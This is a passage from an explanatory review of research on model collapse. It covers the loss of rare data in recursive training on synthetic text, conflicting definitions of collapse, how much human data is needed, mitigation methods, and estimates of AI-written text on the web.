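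Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) analyzed what happens when synthetic data lacks the rare part of the distribution. According to a summary by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, error then stops following the usual scaling law. Enough human data restores the benefit of scale, but no amount of purely synthetic data can. The amount of human data needed depends on how much of the rare part is missing. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes the rare part as cut off rather than evenly thinned, and recommends that tests for synthetic text examine that part instead of averages.

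This is consistent with the finding that accumulation keeps error bounded, because a model's error can stay below a fixed limit while the model improves more slowly than it would have with human data.

### Eight definitions of collapse

In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three concern average error on real data: a catastrophic increase, any increase at all, or growth without limit. Four concern the model's output: its variance shrinks to nothing, distinct groups in the data merge or vanish, rare cases disappear, or the model produces things that don't occur in real data. The eighth is a change in the scaling law.

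Researchers can therefore disagree about whether similar results show collapse. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. They called this collapse because the error had increased. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took similar results as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped increasing.

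A single paper can also use "collapse" in more than one sense. Shumailov and colleagues describe collapse as the loss of rare cases followed by a loss of variance. They also prove that the expected distance between the fitted bell curve and the original grows without limit. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the drifting mean, not the shrinking variance. With 100 numbers per generation and the unbiased estimate of variance, the mean's expected squared drift after 100 generations is 100 × σ²/100 = σ², which is a root-mean-square drift of one original standard deviation.

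In the example with words, repeated sampling eventually leaves only one word. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the number of generations this takes is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution. That estimate is too high when there are many different words, because a standard result from population genetics shows that the average is at most about twice the number of items in the sample. For a dataset as large as the web, both calculations give trillions of generations, but rare words start disappearing in the first generation.

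Schaeffer and colleagues expect that average error won't grow catastrophically as long as synthetic text accumulates alongside human text. They also expect models to lose some rare cases, though nobody knows how many. This forecast agrees with the experiments above, where small amounts of human data or accumulation preserved average performance better than they preserved variety. However, Schaeffer and Koyejo also worked on the accumulation study, so the two papers are not fully independent.

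### How much human text is enough

Researchers still disagree about how much human data prevents collapse, partly because they define collapse differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, the straight-line model trained on accumulating data collapses even though its error is bounded.

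*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed shares of human data are not enough, and concludes from its own mathematical analysis that more is needed than earlier work implied. The journalist Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, reports on research suggesting that even tiny amounts of human data may be enough. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes the same conflict in the wider literature, where a small share of synthetic data does significant harm in some settings and is useful in others.

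Changing how models are trained may also help. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) reports on a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* of a method called truncated cross-entropy. The method gives less weight to words the model already predicts with great confidence, so that training concentrates on less predictable ones. With this method, the share of synthetic data could be more than 2.3 times as high before models showed signs of collapse.

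Another option is to use several models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that variety among the models reduces the loss of knowledge. This fits Schaffelder and Gatt's finding that four source models gave better results than one. The 2025 paper also cites earlier studies in which larger models and datasets made collapse worse.

### Machine-written text on the web

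The web will contain some of today's model output when developers collect the next training sets. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, through an AI-writing detector. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them.

That figure includes many pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The share was 35% among pages dated after the release, but Pew Research Center notes in its methodology that only about 10% to 15% of pages give a date, and these may not represent the rest. Pew also cites a 2026 study by Dolezal and colleagues, who used the Internet Archive and found that AI had written or helped write text on 35% of newly published websites.

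The 10% figure is less than half of the 24% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for August 2026. Both figures include edited pages, but the Pew researchers counted these only above a threshold. Detector results remain uncertain for individual pages. The Pew study's detector flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, when hardly any could have been AI-written in this sense.

Neither estimate measures machine translation separately. The Pew sample covers only English, so it can't show how much text in other languages is machine-translated. Machine translation could matter more for languages in which people publish little.

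Model-written pages are also changing the style of the web. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, the frequency of em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. Words that models favor, such as "delve" and "testament", more than doubled in frequency. Em dashes also became more common in Liu's experiment, but the trend on the web doesn't require repeated training, only that people publish what current models write.

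The web most resembles the accumulation condition, because old human pages stay online while new human and synthetic pages appear. Even among recent pages, the synthetic share is 35%, lower than in the accumulation experiment, where synthetic text already made up half of the second model's training data. The web's synthetic text also comes from several developers' models, and people select and edit some of it before posting.

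The resemblance is only partial because developers train on a selection of the available text. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an experiment in which each new model trained on a fixed-size sample from a growing pool of data. The models' error appeared to stabilize, but as of early 2025 nobody had proved that it must. If selection favors conventional writing, it could also reduce variety, as the filter in the story experiment did.

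Developers can reduce the share of AI text in their training data by choosing sources that contain less of it. In the first half of 2026, AI writing appeared on about 9% of .com pages but about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Developers can also keep using text collected before ChatGPT, which leading laboratories already have. Neither .edu and .gov pages nor older text can replace recent human writing on new subjects, which developers have to find among pages where AI text is much more common.
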